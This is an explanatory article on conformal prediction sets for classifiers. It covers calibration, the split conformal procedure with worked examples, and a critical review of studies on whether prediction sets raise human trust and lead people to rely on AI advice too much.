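# Human trust in AI systems that present set-valued predictions, and the risk of overreliance

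## What is a set-valued prediction?

A set-valued prediction is a machine-learning output that lists several candidate answers for one case, whereas most models return a single answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a doctor who sees patients remotely and uses a model to help read their photographs. For one photograph of a rash, the model returns pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and CTCL, a lymphoma of the skin. Such a list, called a prediction set, usually comes with a coverage figure such as 90%, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer.

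The usual way to build prediction sets is conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025). When Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) reviewed earlier papers on the method, they found none that had involved human experts, so they ran a small experiment, reported in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*. People who saw prediction sets while labelling pictures reported much more trust in the model than people who saw one answer, but they labelled the pictures no better. The extra trust may be harmless, or it may lead people to follow the model when they should not. To tell which, we need to know where the sets come from and to distinguish trusting a model from relying on it.

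### How a classifier scores its answers

These models are classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, such as four diseases or a hundred kinds of object. A neural-network classifier computes one raw number for each answer. A formula called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total, giving positive fractions that add up to 1. For example, raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 for fox, dog and cat become softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's single answer is the one with the highest value, here fox, and software often shows that value beside it as a "confidence" of 67%.

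This arithmetic does not guarantee that the model is right 67% of the time. A classifier is calibrated if its values match how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions with a value of 0.8, 80 should be correct. It reports that the large networks of the time were far from calibrated. A 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into a hundred categories had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while a much older five-layer design was close to calibrated. Training is part of the reason. The usual training penalty keeps falling as the network gives the right answer a higher value, so a network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can still lower the penalty by raising those values. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while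 the probabilities got worse.

Newer image classifiers tend instead to be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent and three older networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. On familiar kinds of picture, the recent networks were right more often than their softmax values implied. ConvNeXt, a recent network, labelled 86.2% of the pictures correctly, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The older Vision Transformer was right less often, at 81.8%, but its gap was only 3.8 points. Rescaling the raw numbers using held-out data reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points. The benefit faded as the test pictures became more distorted, and on badly distorted pictures the rescaling made one recent network's calibration worse.

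According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the later stages of a language model's training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, make its probabilities significantly less well calibrated. A person who sees "67%" therefore has no fixed rule for adjusting it up or down.

### One answer, k answers or a set

The simplest display, called top-1, shows only the model's most likely answer and hides how close the second most likely came. A top-k display shows the k most likely answers, with k the same for every case. For example, a top-3 display of dog breeds lists three breeds whether the photograph shows an obvious poodle or an unrecognizable blur. The viewer gets alternatives, but Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, point out that a list of fixed length gives no information about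 uncertainty. The designer also can't choose the error rate in advance, and can only pick k and then measure how often the right answer is missing.

A prediction set is the output of a function that maps each input to a subset of the possible answers. The subset may hold one answer, many or none, so its length varies from case to case. A well-designed set is short on easy cases and long on hard ones. Cresswell and colleagues measured how much this shortens the sets on three tasks, choosing the error rate of their conformal sets to match that of a top-3 display. The figures below describe only the model's output, before any person used it.

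| Task | Likeliest answer is right | Right answer in top 3 | Right answer in conformal set | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects photographed from awkward angles (20 classes) | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Naming the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 classes) | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Naming the type of entity a word refers to in a Wikipedia sentence (10 classes) | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

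For objects and entities, the sets contained the correct answer about as often as lists fixed at three answers did, while averaging fewer than two answers. The comparison is less clear for the emotion task, where the sets were shorter but also missed the correct answer more often.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction corrects for the unreliability of softmax values by using the model's results on cases with known answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which requires no retraining. In what follows, f(x)_y is the softmax value the classifier gives to answer y on case x.

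1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates use 500 as an example of a moderate number.
2. For each calibration case, take the softmax value of the right answer and subtract it from 1. This is the score, s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y. It is close to 0 when the model put nearly all the weight on the right answer and close to 1 when it put hardly any there.
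3. Choose an error rate α, for example 0.1 for a target coverage of 90%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q̂, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. In statistical terms, q̂ is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n quantile of the calibration scores.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer and put into the set each answer whose score is at most q̂. This is the same as keeping every answer with a softmax value of at least 1 − q̂.

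The resulting sets satisfy

1 − α ≤ P(the right answer is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The left-hand inequality is the coverage guarantee, which applies to the average over many cases and not to each case. The right-hand inequality holds when the scores have no ties, and it limits how far coverage can exceed the target. With 500 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage lies between 90% and 90.2%. Because the user fixes coverage in advance, Bellotti and Zhao judge a conformal predictor mainly by the size of its sets, with smaller sets being better. Raising the coverage target tends to make the sets larger.

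### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts wildlife photographs into fox, dog, wolf and cat. We calibrate it on nine labelled photographs, which are too few for serious use but few enough to work through by hand. Its softmax values for the correct animal are 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.73, 0.62, 0.49, 0.30 and 0.14. Subtracting each value from 1 gives the scores, in ascending order: 0.04, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.38, 0.51, 0.70 and 0.86. For a target coverage of 80%, α is 0.2 and the position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so the set includes every animal with a softmax value of at least 0.30.

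| New photograph | Fox | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in clear daylight | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | fox |
| B, at dusk | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.02 | fox, dog, wolf |
| C, badly blurred | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 | empty |

Photograph C gets an empty set because no animal reaches 0.30. An empty set always misses the right answer, so it counts towards the allowed 20% error rate. A viewer could easily misread it as meaning that the photograph shows none of the four animals. Some variants of the method avoid empty sets by always including at least the most likely answer.

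If the target is raised to 90%, the position becomes 9, the threshold rises to 0.86 and the softmax value needed for entry drops to 0.14. The sets for A and B stay the same, but C goes from no animals to all four, even though its softmax values haven't changed. Nine cases are too few for a target of 95%, because the position would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10 and there is no tenth score. The rule then makes the threshold infinite, so every set contains every animal.

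### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from a single source satisfy it. If a tenth photograph is exchangeable with the nine above, the unknown score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so the chance that it is among the lowest eight is 8 in 10. It is among the lowest eight exactly when it is no higher than the eighth of the nine old scores, which is the condition for the right answer to enter the set. With n calibration cases, one new case and any α of at least 1/(n + 1), the probability that the set contains the right answer is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α.

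This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores were random noise, the sets would still reach their coverage, but they would be arbitrary sets of answers, large enough to include the right one by luck. The new cases must resemble the calibration cases, although the training data need not. This requirement can easily fail in practice. If the wildlife photographers switch to night cameras after the calibration, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the 80% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

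Most experiments with people have used a variant called Regularised Adaptive Prediction Sets (RAPS), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020). RAPS ranks the answers and scores each one by the running total of softmax values down to its place, plus a penalty for places below a chosen rank. The penalty stops the noisy ordering of very unlikely answers from enlarging the sets. For one ImageNet classifier at a target coverage of 90%, the average set held 2 answers with the penalty and 19 without it.

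### Trust and reliance

Coverage is a property of the model's output, separate from how people respond to it. Researchers divide that response into trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with automatic systems, defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine, or someone else, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. In their account, attitudes shape intentions, but people act on those intentions only as far as circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. A person may also have to rely on a system she trusts little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

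Studies usually measure trust with a rating, for instance from 1 to 10, and reliance through the decisions people make. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people followed AI advice when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong. They argue that trust ratings cannot measure this, because someone may rate a system highly without having assessed its advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so this literature provides much less evidence about professionals working in their own field.

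Overreliance means following the model when the person would have done better not to. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security flaw despite having the expertise to act differently. People seldom overrely on purpose. Underreliance means departing from the model when the person would have done better to follow it. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their benefits. The same people can make both errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied a quiz game in which teams could consult AI systems. It found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first.

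Many papers use a simpler definition, in which overreliance is accepting incorrect advice and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. This works well enough for a single answer but is harder to apply to a set. A set of five answers that includes the right one counts as correct in terms of coverage, but it also contains four wrong answers that the person could choose. Comparing the person's decision with the one they would have made alone avoids this difficulty, but it requires the experimenter to find out what that decision would have been.

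### From a set to a decision

Decisions often require acting on one option, but a prediction set may contain several. Cresswell and colleagues call this the main drawback of prediction sets. They propose giving the set to a person, who combines it with her own judgement.

A prediction set does not show which of its members are likelier, so Hullman and colleagues argue that there is no single best way to use one. In their example, adapted here to three diseases, a doctor gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 before she sees the model's output. The model then returns the set {B, C} with a stated coverage of 95%. If she uses the set to check her earlier judgement, she might assign 95% to the set and divide it between B and C in her original ratio of two to one, which gives B about 63% and C about 32%, and leaves 5% for A. A doctor who takes the set as final would rule out A and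 treat B and C as equally likely. A very cautious doctor might ignore the probabilities and choose the treatment whose worst result across B and C is the least bad. The first calculation is not strictly correct, because it rests on a false assumption about how the sets are produced, but Hullman and colleagues include it as a plausible account of what people do.

In a study of image labelling, some participants said they chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others said they read the set first and used it to limit the labels they considered. Reading the set first saves effort when there are hundreds of possible labels, but a person who never looks beyond the set will be wrong whenever the right answer is missing from it. A person who chooses a label first and doesn't find it in the set has to decide whether to keep it, and that decision depends partly on how much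 they trust the model.

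## Does showing a set raise people's trust in the model?

In the experiment by Babbar and colleagues, people who saw prediction sets rated their trust in the model at 8.00 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.87 for people who saw single answers. This is the main direct evidence that sets raise trust, but the experiment used 30 people and 18 photographs, and the choice of photographs favoured the sets.

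### How the experiment worked

*Set Valued Predictions for Human-AI Teams*, a master's thesis by Babbar (2022), describes how the team trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred categories such as pine tree and willow tree. The classifier labelled about 65% of new photographs correctly. The team then recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, excluded anyone who mislabelled the easy photographs in an opening test, and continued until each of two groups had 15 people.

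Both groups labelled the same photographs. One group saw the model's top-1 answer beside each photograph, and the other saw a RAPS set with a target coverage of 90%. On CIFAR-100 these sets held 3.75 labels on average. For each photograph, participants chose a category, then rated their confidence and how useful the model's output was. After the last photograph, they answered a single question about their overall trust in the model's predictions. All ratings ran from 1 to 10. Babbar mentions no feedback, so participants apparently never learned which labels were right. The number of photographs is 18 in the thesis but 15 on the team's poster, which matches their second experiment.

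| Measure | Top-1 group | RAPS group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | 5.87 | 8.00 | below 0.001 |
| Usefulness, all photographs | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
| Usefulness, easiest six | 6.07 | 6.35 | 0.438 |
| Usefulness, hardest six | 5.30 | 7.28 | 0.001 |
| Confidence, all photographs | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.082 |
| Confidence, easiest six | 7.88 | 8.82 | 0.013 |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 76% | 76% | 0.999 |
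| Accuracy, easiest six | 90% | 87% | 0.486 |
| Accuracy, hardest six | 64% | 66% | 0.828 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two displays had the same effect. The trust gap is too large to attribute to chance differences between people, but its size is uncertain because each group had only 15 people. The reported spread of the ratings implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.2 points.

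The result for confidence on the easiest photographs is weaker. Participants with sets were almost a point more confident there but no more accurate, which would be worrying if the difference were real. But the team made ten comparisons between these two groups, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005 here. The results for trust and overall usefulness meet that threshold, but the confidence result does not.

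These p-values also account only for chance variation in which people took part. Every participant saw the same 18 photographs and the same classifier's output, so we can't tell from the p-values whether other photographs would have produced the same gap.

### The choice of photographs

Babbar and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 test photographs into three levels of difficulty by how evenly the model spread its softmax values. They chose six photographs from each level, including two for which the top-1 answer was wrong but the RAPS set contained the right answer. The top-1 group therefore saw right answers on 12 of the 18 photographs, or 67%, which matches the classifier's real accuracy.

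The selection of photographs favored the sets. By design, the sets contained the right answer on those six photographs. On the other twelve, the top-1 answer was evidently right, and a RAPS set normally includes the top-1 answer. Coverage on the 18 photographs was therefore probably 100%, although the sets were built to reach 90%. If 18 photographs had been drawn at random, about two of the sets would be expected to miss the right answer, and the chance of no misses would be about 15%.

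Some of the extra trust may have been warranted, because the question asked about the model's predictions, and the predictions in the RAPS group included the right answer more often. Both groups worked with the same classifier, so a person judging the classifier itself had no reason to trust it more in one group than in the other. The ratings can't show how much extra trust was justified, because a rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular share of right answers. Participants in the two groups were equally accurate, so they got no measurable benefit from the sets. The extra trust could still have been warranted, because a source can be reliable without helping the person who consults it.

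The photographs also made the model's mistakes unusually easy to spot. Two of the six easiest had a wrong top-1 answer, although a classifier is presumably wrong on far fewer than a third of the cases where it is most certain. Someone who clearly sees a willow tree labelled "bicycle" can tell without feedback that the model makes mistakes. The top-1 group labelled 90% of the easiest six correctly, or 5.4 photographs on average. If the model was right on four of the six, participants must have correctly overruled it on at least 1.4 of the other two, or 70% of the time.

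Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot show whether the sets raised trust or the wrong answers lowered it. The observed figures could arise if both groups began at 8 and the top-1 group lost about two points, or if both began at 6 and the RAPS group gained two. The groups may also have differed from the start in how readily they trust machines. Later experiments have handled this better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay people using an AI system for skin cancer, participants first answered questions about their general tendency to trust AI, then completed a trust questionnaire with several items after reading about the system, and rated their trust again during the task.

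Babbar acknowledges in the thesis that the findings may not hold in practice, because the groups of participants were small and the photographs came from a toy dataset. Babbar also warns about unwarranted trust and overreliance.

### A list with random labels

The thesis also reports a control group of fifteen new participants, who labelled the same photographs. Beside each photograph, they saw a list containing the model's top-1 answer and three labels drawn at random from the hundred categories. Their average trust was 5.73, almost the same as with the top-1 answer alone, so turning an answer into a list is not enough to raise trust.

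Babbar concludes that a set adds value only if it captures the model's real uncertainty. The control supports a narrower conclusion, because the random lists differed from the RAPS sets in two ways. When the top-1 answer was wrong, three random labels had only about a 3% chance of including the right one, so this group's lists lacked the right answer on about six photographs. Most of the added labels would also have looked absurd, which may have offset any trust the model gained from the list format. Testing a list of the top-1 answer and three lookalikes, with the right answer left out, would separate the two effects. If people trusted that list as much as a RAPS set, the plausibility of the added labels would be enough to explain the gap.

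The comparison has some smaller faults. The team compared the new group with the RAPS group from the first comparison, so they did not randomly assign people to these two displays. Some of the printed p-values also look like errors. Those for usefulness and confidence match the ones from the comparison with top-1 answers, and the one for trust is 0.008, although the effect size printed next to it implies about 0.001. The difference in trust is clear with either value.

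### Why a set might raise trust

One explanation is that the top-1 group lost trust each time they saw the model make a mistake. Evidence from other tasks fits this. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists checked photographs of filled pill bottles with an AI system's help and rated their trust after every trial. A mistake by the system lowered trust more than a correct recommendation raised it. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's stated confidence affects whether people believe its answers, but its observed accuracy more strongly affects whether they accept them. In the second experiment by Babbar and colleagues, where 3 of the 15 RAPS sets lacked the right answer, trust in the model with RAPS sets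 averaged 6.87, down from 8.00. This drop is only suggestive, because that experiment used different people and photographs.

A set's mistakes may also be harder to notice than a single answer's, because a set of four labels counts as right if any one of them is. A participant who cannot identify a blurred animal will often find her own guess in the set and take that as agreement. Without feedback, she has little else to judge the model by. The RAPS group labelled 24% of the photographs wrongly, and some of those wrong labels were probably in the sets, so the model's output would have seemed to match the participant's guess. If this explanation is right, people would trust sets more even if the sets contained the right answer no more often than a top-1 display did.

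People may also read a longer list as an honest admission of doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express uncertainty in words, cites research showing that confident human speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient. It is doubtful that this carries over to a list of labels. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, found that information conveying high uncertainty did not make an AI system seem more transparent. Transparency is not the same as honesty, but a display that seems honest would normally also seem transparent.

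A final possible explanation is the coverage figure. A statement that the set contains the right answer 90% of the time sounds carefully measured, and Hullman and colleagues suggest that doctors and other experts may find such a figure familiar even if they struggle to interpret it correctly. In describing the procedure, Babbar does not say whether participants saw the 90% figure, and it cannot explain the result if they did not.

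The explanations are compatible, and more than one may be at work. They do make different predictions, which fairly simple experiments could test:

| Explanation | Possible experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible wrong answers cost trust | Use only photographs on which the top-1 answer is right | The trust gap disappears |
| A list is harder to catch out | Compare a top-1 model that is right 90% of the time with sets that have 90% coverage | People still trust the sets more, especially the longer ones |
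| Admitting doubt looks honest | Show the top-1 answer with and without a remark that the model is unsure | The remark raises trust |
| A percentage looks rigorous | Show the same sets with and without the coverage figure | The figure raises trust |

The first experiment is the most pressing because it would show whether the other three explanations are needed. Asking about trust at both the start and the end would show whether one display raises trust or the other lowers it.

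### Replications and other displays of uncertainty

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the trust result. Jessica Hullman wrote in March 2024 that only a handful of controlled studies had looked at how people use prediction sets. Her laboratory ran a much larger one, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), which compared sets with top-1 and top-k displays. It mainly measured how accurately people labelled images. It also measured how much they would pay for each display, but this shows how much they valued the display and is not a trust rating. The closest evidence on trust therefore comes from studies of other ways to show uncertainty, and it is mixed.

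The pill-checking experiment by Kim and colleagues is a useful comparison because it avoids the main problem with the CIFAR-100 experiment. All the pharmacists received the same recommendations to accept or reject a bottle, and 82% of the recommendations were correct. Half the pharmacists also saw a small chart of how certain the system was. To make it, the system ran its prediction 50 times with random parts of the network switched off and plotted the resulting probabilities. Since the recommendations were identical, any difference in trust had to come from the chart or from differences between the two groups of pharmacists.

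After 100 trials with feedback, the pharmacists who had the chart trusted the system more, but the evidence is weak. The reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole session did not differ significantly between the groups.

The trial-to-trial changes in trust are more informative. Trust rose more with the chart than without it when the system approved a correctly filled bottle, and fell further when it approved a wrongly filled one. The chart seems to have made trust depend more on whether an approval was correct. But when the system correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust fell in the group with the chart and rose in the group without it. A correct recommendation should not lower trust, and the chart may have made those rejections look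 unreliable.

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians judged outlines that a model had drawn on spinal scans. They also reported more trust when they had uncertainty information, and rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 with it and 3.2 without it. Among resident physicians, who are still in training, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. The physicians also finished each review about 15% faster, in 38.6 seconds instead of 45.2. They may have been faster because the display directed them to the doubtful parts of the outline, or because they checked less.

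With language models, expressions of doubt have more often lowered trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested structured messages about the risks of using language models for health information. The 384 people who received a message rated their trust at 2.73 on average, compared with 3.13 for the 116 who did not. Their confidence in deciding when to rely on a model stayed the same. However, these messages were general warnings, which don't help people tell doubtful answers from solid ones.

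Hedged wording does vary from answer to answer, and it also tends to reduce trust. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites a series of studies in which words such as "might" and "possibly" lowered trust, while words such as "definitely" raised it even when the answer was wrong. This counts against the idea that admitting doubt looks honest, at least when people cannot check the answers. The research on human speakers found that hedging helped only after the confident speaker had been proved wrong. Participants in the CIFAR-100 experiment could see many of the mistakes themselves, so a version of the honesty explanation could still apply there.

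How a model's uncertainty is shown can matter as much as whether it is shown. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three levels of detail in a large experiment on decisions made with a language model. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, led people to agree with the model more often. Showing one level of uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on the relations stated in the answer also made them less confident, and they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking elsewhere. None of these measures is a trust rating.

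The effect may also depend on how good people are with numbers. *Is Uncertain Data Less Believable?* (2025) examined charts of data, with no AI involved. Showing uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, made the charts harder to understand, which made people less inclined to update their beliefs. But among people who were good with numbers, it also increased trust, which made them more inclined to update. If prediction sets work the same way, an average over 15 people could depend heavily on how many of them are good with numbers, which Babbar and colleagues did not report measuring.

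## When does a person rely on a set too much?

Extra trust does harm only if it leads people to worse decisions, so the evidence has to come from the answers they give. When a person sees a prediction set and then gives one answer, there are four possible combinations:

| | Person answers inside the set | Person answers outside the set |
|---|---|---|
| Set contains the right answer | Right or wrong, depending on her choice | Always wrong |
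| Set misses the right answer | Always wrong | Right or wrong, depending on her choice |

A person will have more cases in the bottom-left cell if they follow sets too readily, and more in the top-right cell if they disregard them too readily.

A trust rating can't show how a person's answers divide among these cells. Even people's own reports of how much they rely on a system are a weak guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how far participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their self-ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether the advice was good.

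Trust ratings can also fail to reflect large differences in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people questions from the American law-school admission test along with single answers from an AI system, six out of ten of which were correct. People who also saw the system's written explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for people who saw its probabilities. Average trust was 4.45 out of 5 with explanations and 4.00 with probabilities, and the trust ratings did not differ significantly. With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in trust, though it was large enough to detect the difference in accuracy.

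### The limits of the adoption rate

The adoption rate, the share of a person's answers that lie inside the set, measures behaviour. But it adds together the two left-hand cells of the table, one of which may be full of right answers while the other contains only mistakes. Suppose two people each work through 100 cases with sets that have 90% coverage, and each answers outside the set 10 times. Person A does so in exactly the 10 cases where the set misses the right answer. Person B does so in 10 cases chosen at random, so on average nine of the sets she rejects contain the right answer.

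| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a set that contains the right answer | 90 | 81 |
| Outside a set that contains the right answer | 0 | 9 |
| Inside a set that misses the right answer | 0 | 9 |
| Outside a set that misses the right answer | 10 | 1 |
| Adoption rate | 90% | 90% |
| Most answers she can get right | 100 | 82 |

Both have an adoption rate of 90%, which looks ideal because it matches the coverage, but B follows nine of the ten wrong sets and can get at most 82 of the 100 cases right. If she never left the set, her maximum would rise to 90. In general, someone who leaves the set at random in a share q of cases can get at most 90 − 80q out of 100 right.

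The adoption rate puts a lower limit on how often a person makes some mistakes. If her adoption rate is 97% and the sets have 90% coverage, at least 7% of her answers must lie inside sets that miss the right answer. If her adoption rate is 85% with the same coverage, at least 5% of her answers must lie outside sets that contain the right answer. When the adoption rate equals the coverage, both limits are zero, and we can't tell from the rate whether she made either kind of mistake.

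Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction for advice that consists of one answer. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which her final answer is the AI's. She overrelies if this share is higher than that of an ideal decision maker who chooses between the same two answers. They divide her losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. If we apply this to sets, nobody with an adoption rate of 90% could do better than Person A, so the whole gap of 18 cases between the two maximums is discrimination loss.

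Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow it more than was ideal, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the shortfall in their scores came from following it on the wrong questions. The main estimate of the ideal result came from the same data as the participants' scores, which tends to make it too high, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

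Getting people to follow advice more often can therefore look like progress even if their judgement is no better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice based on several types of data, with and without written explanations. Explanations raised the study's measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The study found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Person B would show the same pattern if she stopped choosing answers outside the set.

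### Telling reliance from agreement

A person who gives an answer inside the set might have given the same answer without seeing the set, so the answer alone is not evidence of reliance. The table below shows six possible cases for a photograph of a wolf.

| Answer she would give alone | Set | Final answer | Effect of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | fox, dog, wolf | wolf | None, because she already had the right answer |
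| dog | fox, wolf | wolf | Corrected a mistake |
| wolf | fox, dog | fox | Caused a mistake |
| wolf | fox, dog, wolf | fox | Caused a mistake, although it contains the right answer |
| fox | fox, dog | fox | None, because she was wrong already |
| cat | fox, dog, wolf | cat | None, because she ignored useful help |

Five of the six final answers are in the set, but the set changed only three of them. If we count answers inside sets that lack "wolf" as overreliance, we find two cases, and in one of them she would have been wrong without the set too. This count also leaves out the case in which a set that includes "wolf" led her to change her answer from "wolf" to "fox".

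An answer outside the set can also be a sign of reliance. Hullman and colleagues mention that people may favour a label that resembles the members of the set but is not one of them, a possibility suggested by the image-labelling experiment in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. For example, someone who sees "fox, wolf" and answers "coyote" might not have thought of a coyote without the set.

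In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer, so that researchers could tell what they would have answered alone. Eight experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched answers after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because people can agree with wrong advice or switch away from a right answer.

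Ten of the 22 experiments use a more informative pair of measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switched to the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her own answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Both need to be high. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations described only the features behind the advice. But they had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. Reporting only relative AI reliance would have made the examples look like a clear success.

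For prediction sets, a simpler measure counts how often people change their answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong, whether or not the set contains the right answer. It counts the person who switched from "wolf" to "fox" while both were in the set.

The two-step design could understate how much people overrely on a set that is there from the start, because answering first makes them think about the case and may protect them from following the set blindly. A control group that works without the model avoids this problem but shows only the net effect. If people get 70% of cases right alone and 75% with sets, the sets may have corrected 5 mistakes per hundred cases and caused none, or corrected 15 and caused 10. The CIFAR-100 experiment on trust had neither initial answers nor a control group, so its results can't show how much anyone relied on the sets.

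Without a control group, overreliance can look more severe than it is. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, which used visual puzzles, people who also saw a written explanation found the right answer only 16.2% of the time when the AI's answer was wrong. But a control group that worked alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so most people would probably have missed those answers anyway. The comparison is rough because the control group's figure covers all the puzzles, not just those the AI got wrong.

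A person who rejects wrong advice also has to find a better answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI's help. Both always follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so by the usual definition their reliance is close to perfect. Yet Avery can expect to get 82% of the images right and Blake only 55%. The gap must come from the answers they give after rejecting the AI's. The paper recommends judging people's strategies or their overall performance with the AI.

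### What the best use of a set would achieve

Using even a full record of changed answers means judging each decision by its outcome, which can be unfair. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a doctor correctly works out that melanoma is the most likely explanation for what a photograph shows, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Her decision was sound, but it would be marked as a mistake in a count of right answers. Such a count also treats all errors alike, even though missing a melanoma is much worse than testing for one unnecessarily.

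They therefore judge a way of making decisions by its expected loss, which is its average loss over many cases. Their benchmark is an ideal decision maker who knows how often each possible truth occurs with each signal, such as a prediction set. When she sees a signal, she works out the probability of each possible truth and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Let R be her expected loss with the signal. Without it, she knows only how common each truth is and must take the same action every time, which gives an expected loss of R∅. The value of the signal is the difference, Δ = R∅ − R, which is the most that the signal could reduce the expected loss of anyone who has no other information about the case.

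Take an invented clinic with 120 patients and three diseases. A is the right diagnosis for 60 patients, B for 40 and C for 20, which matches the probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in Hullman and colleagues' own example. A model returns one of three sets for each patient:

| Set | Patients with A | Patients with B | Patients with C | Best diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 38 | 2 | 1 | A |
| {A, B} | 20 | 24 | 1 | B |
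| {B, C} | 2 | 14 | 18 | C |

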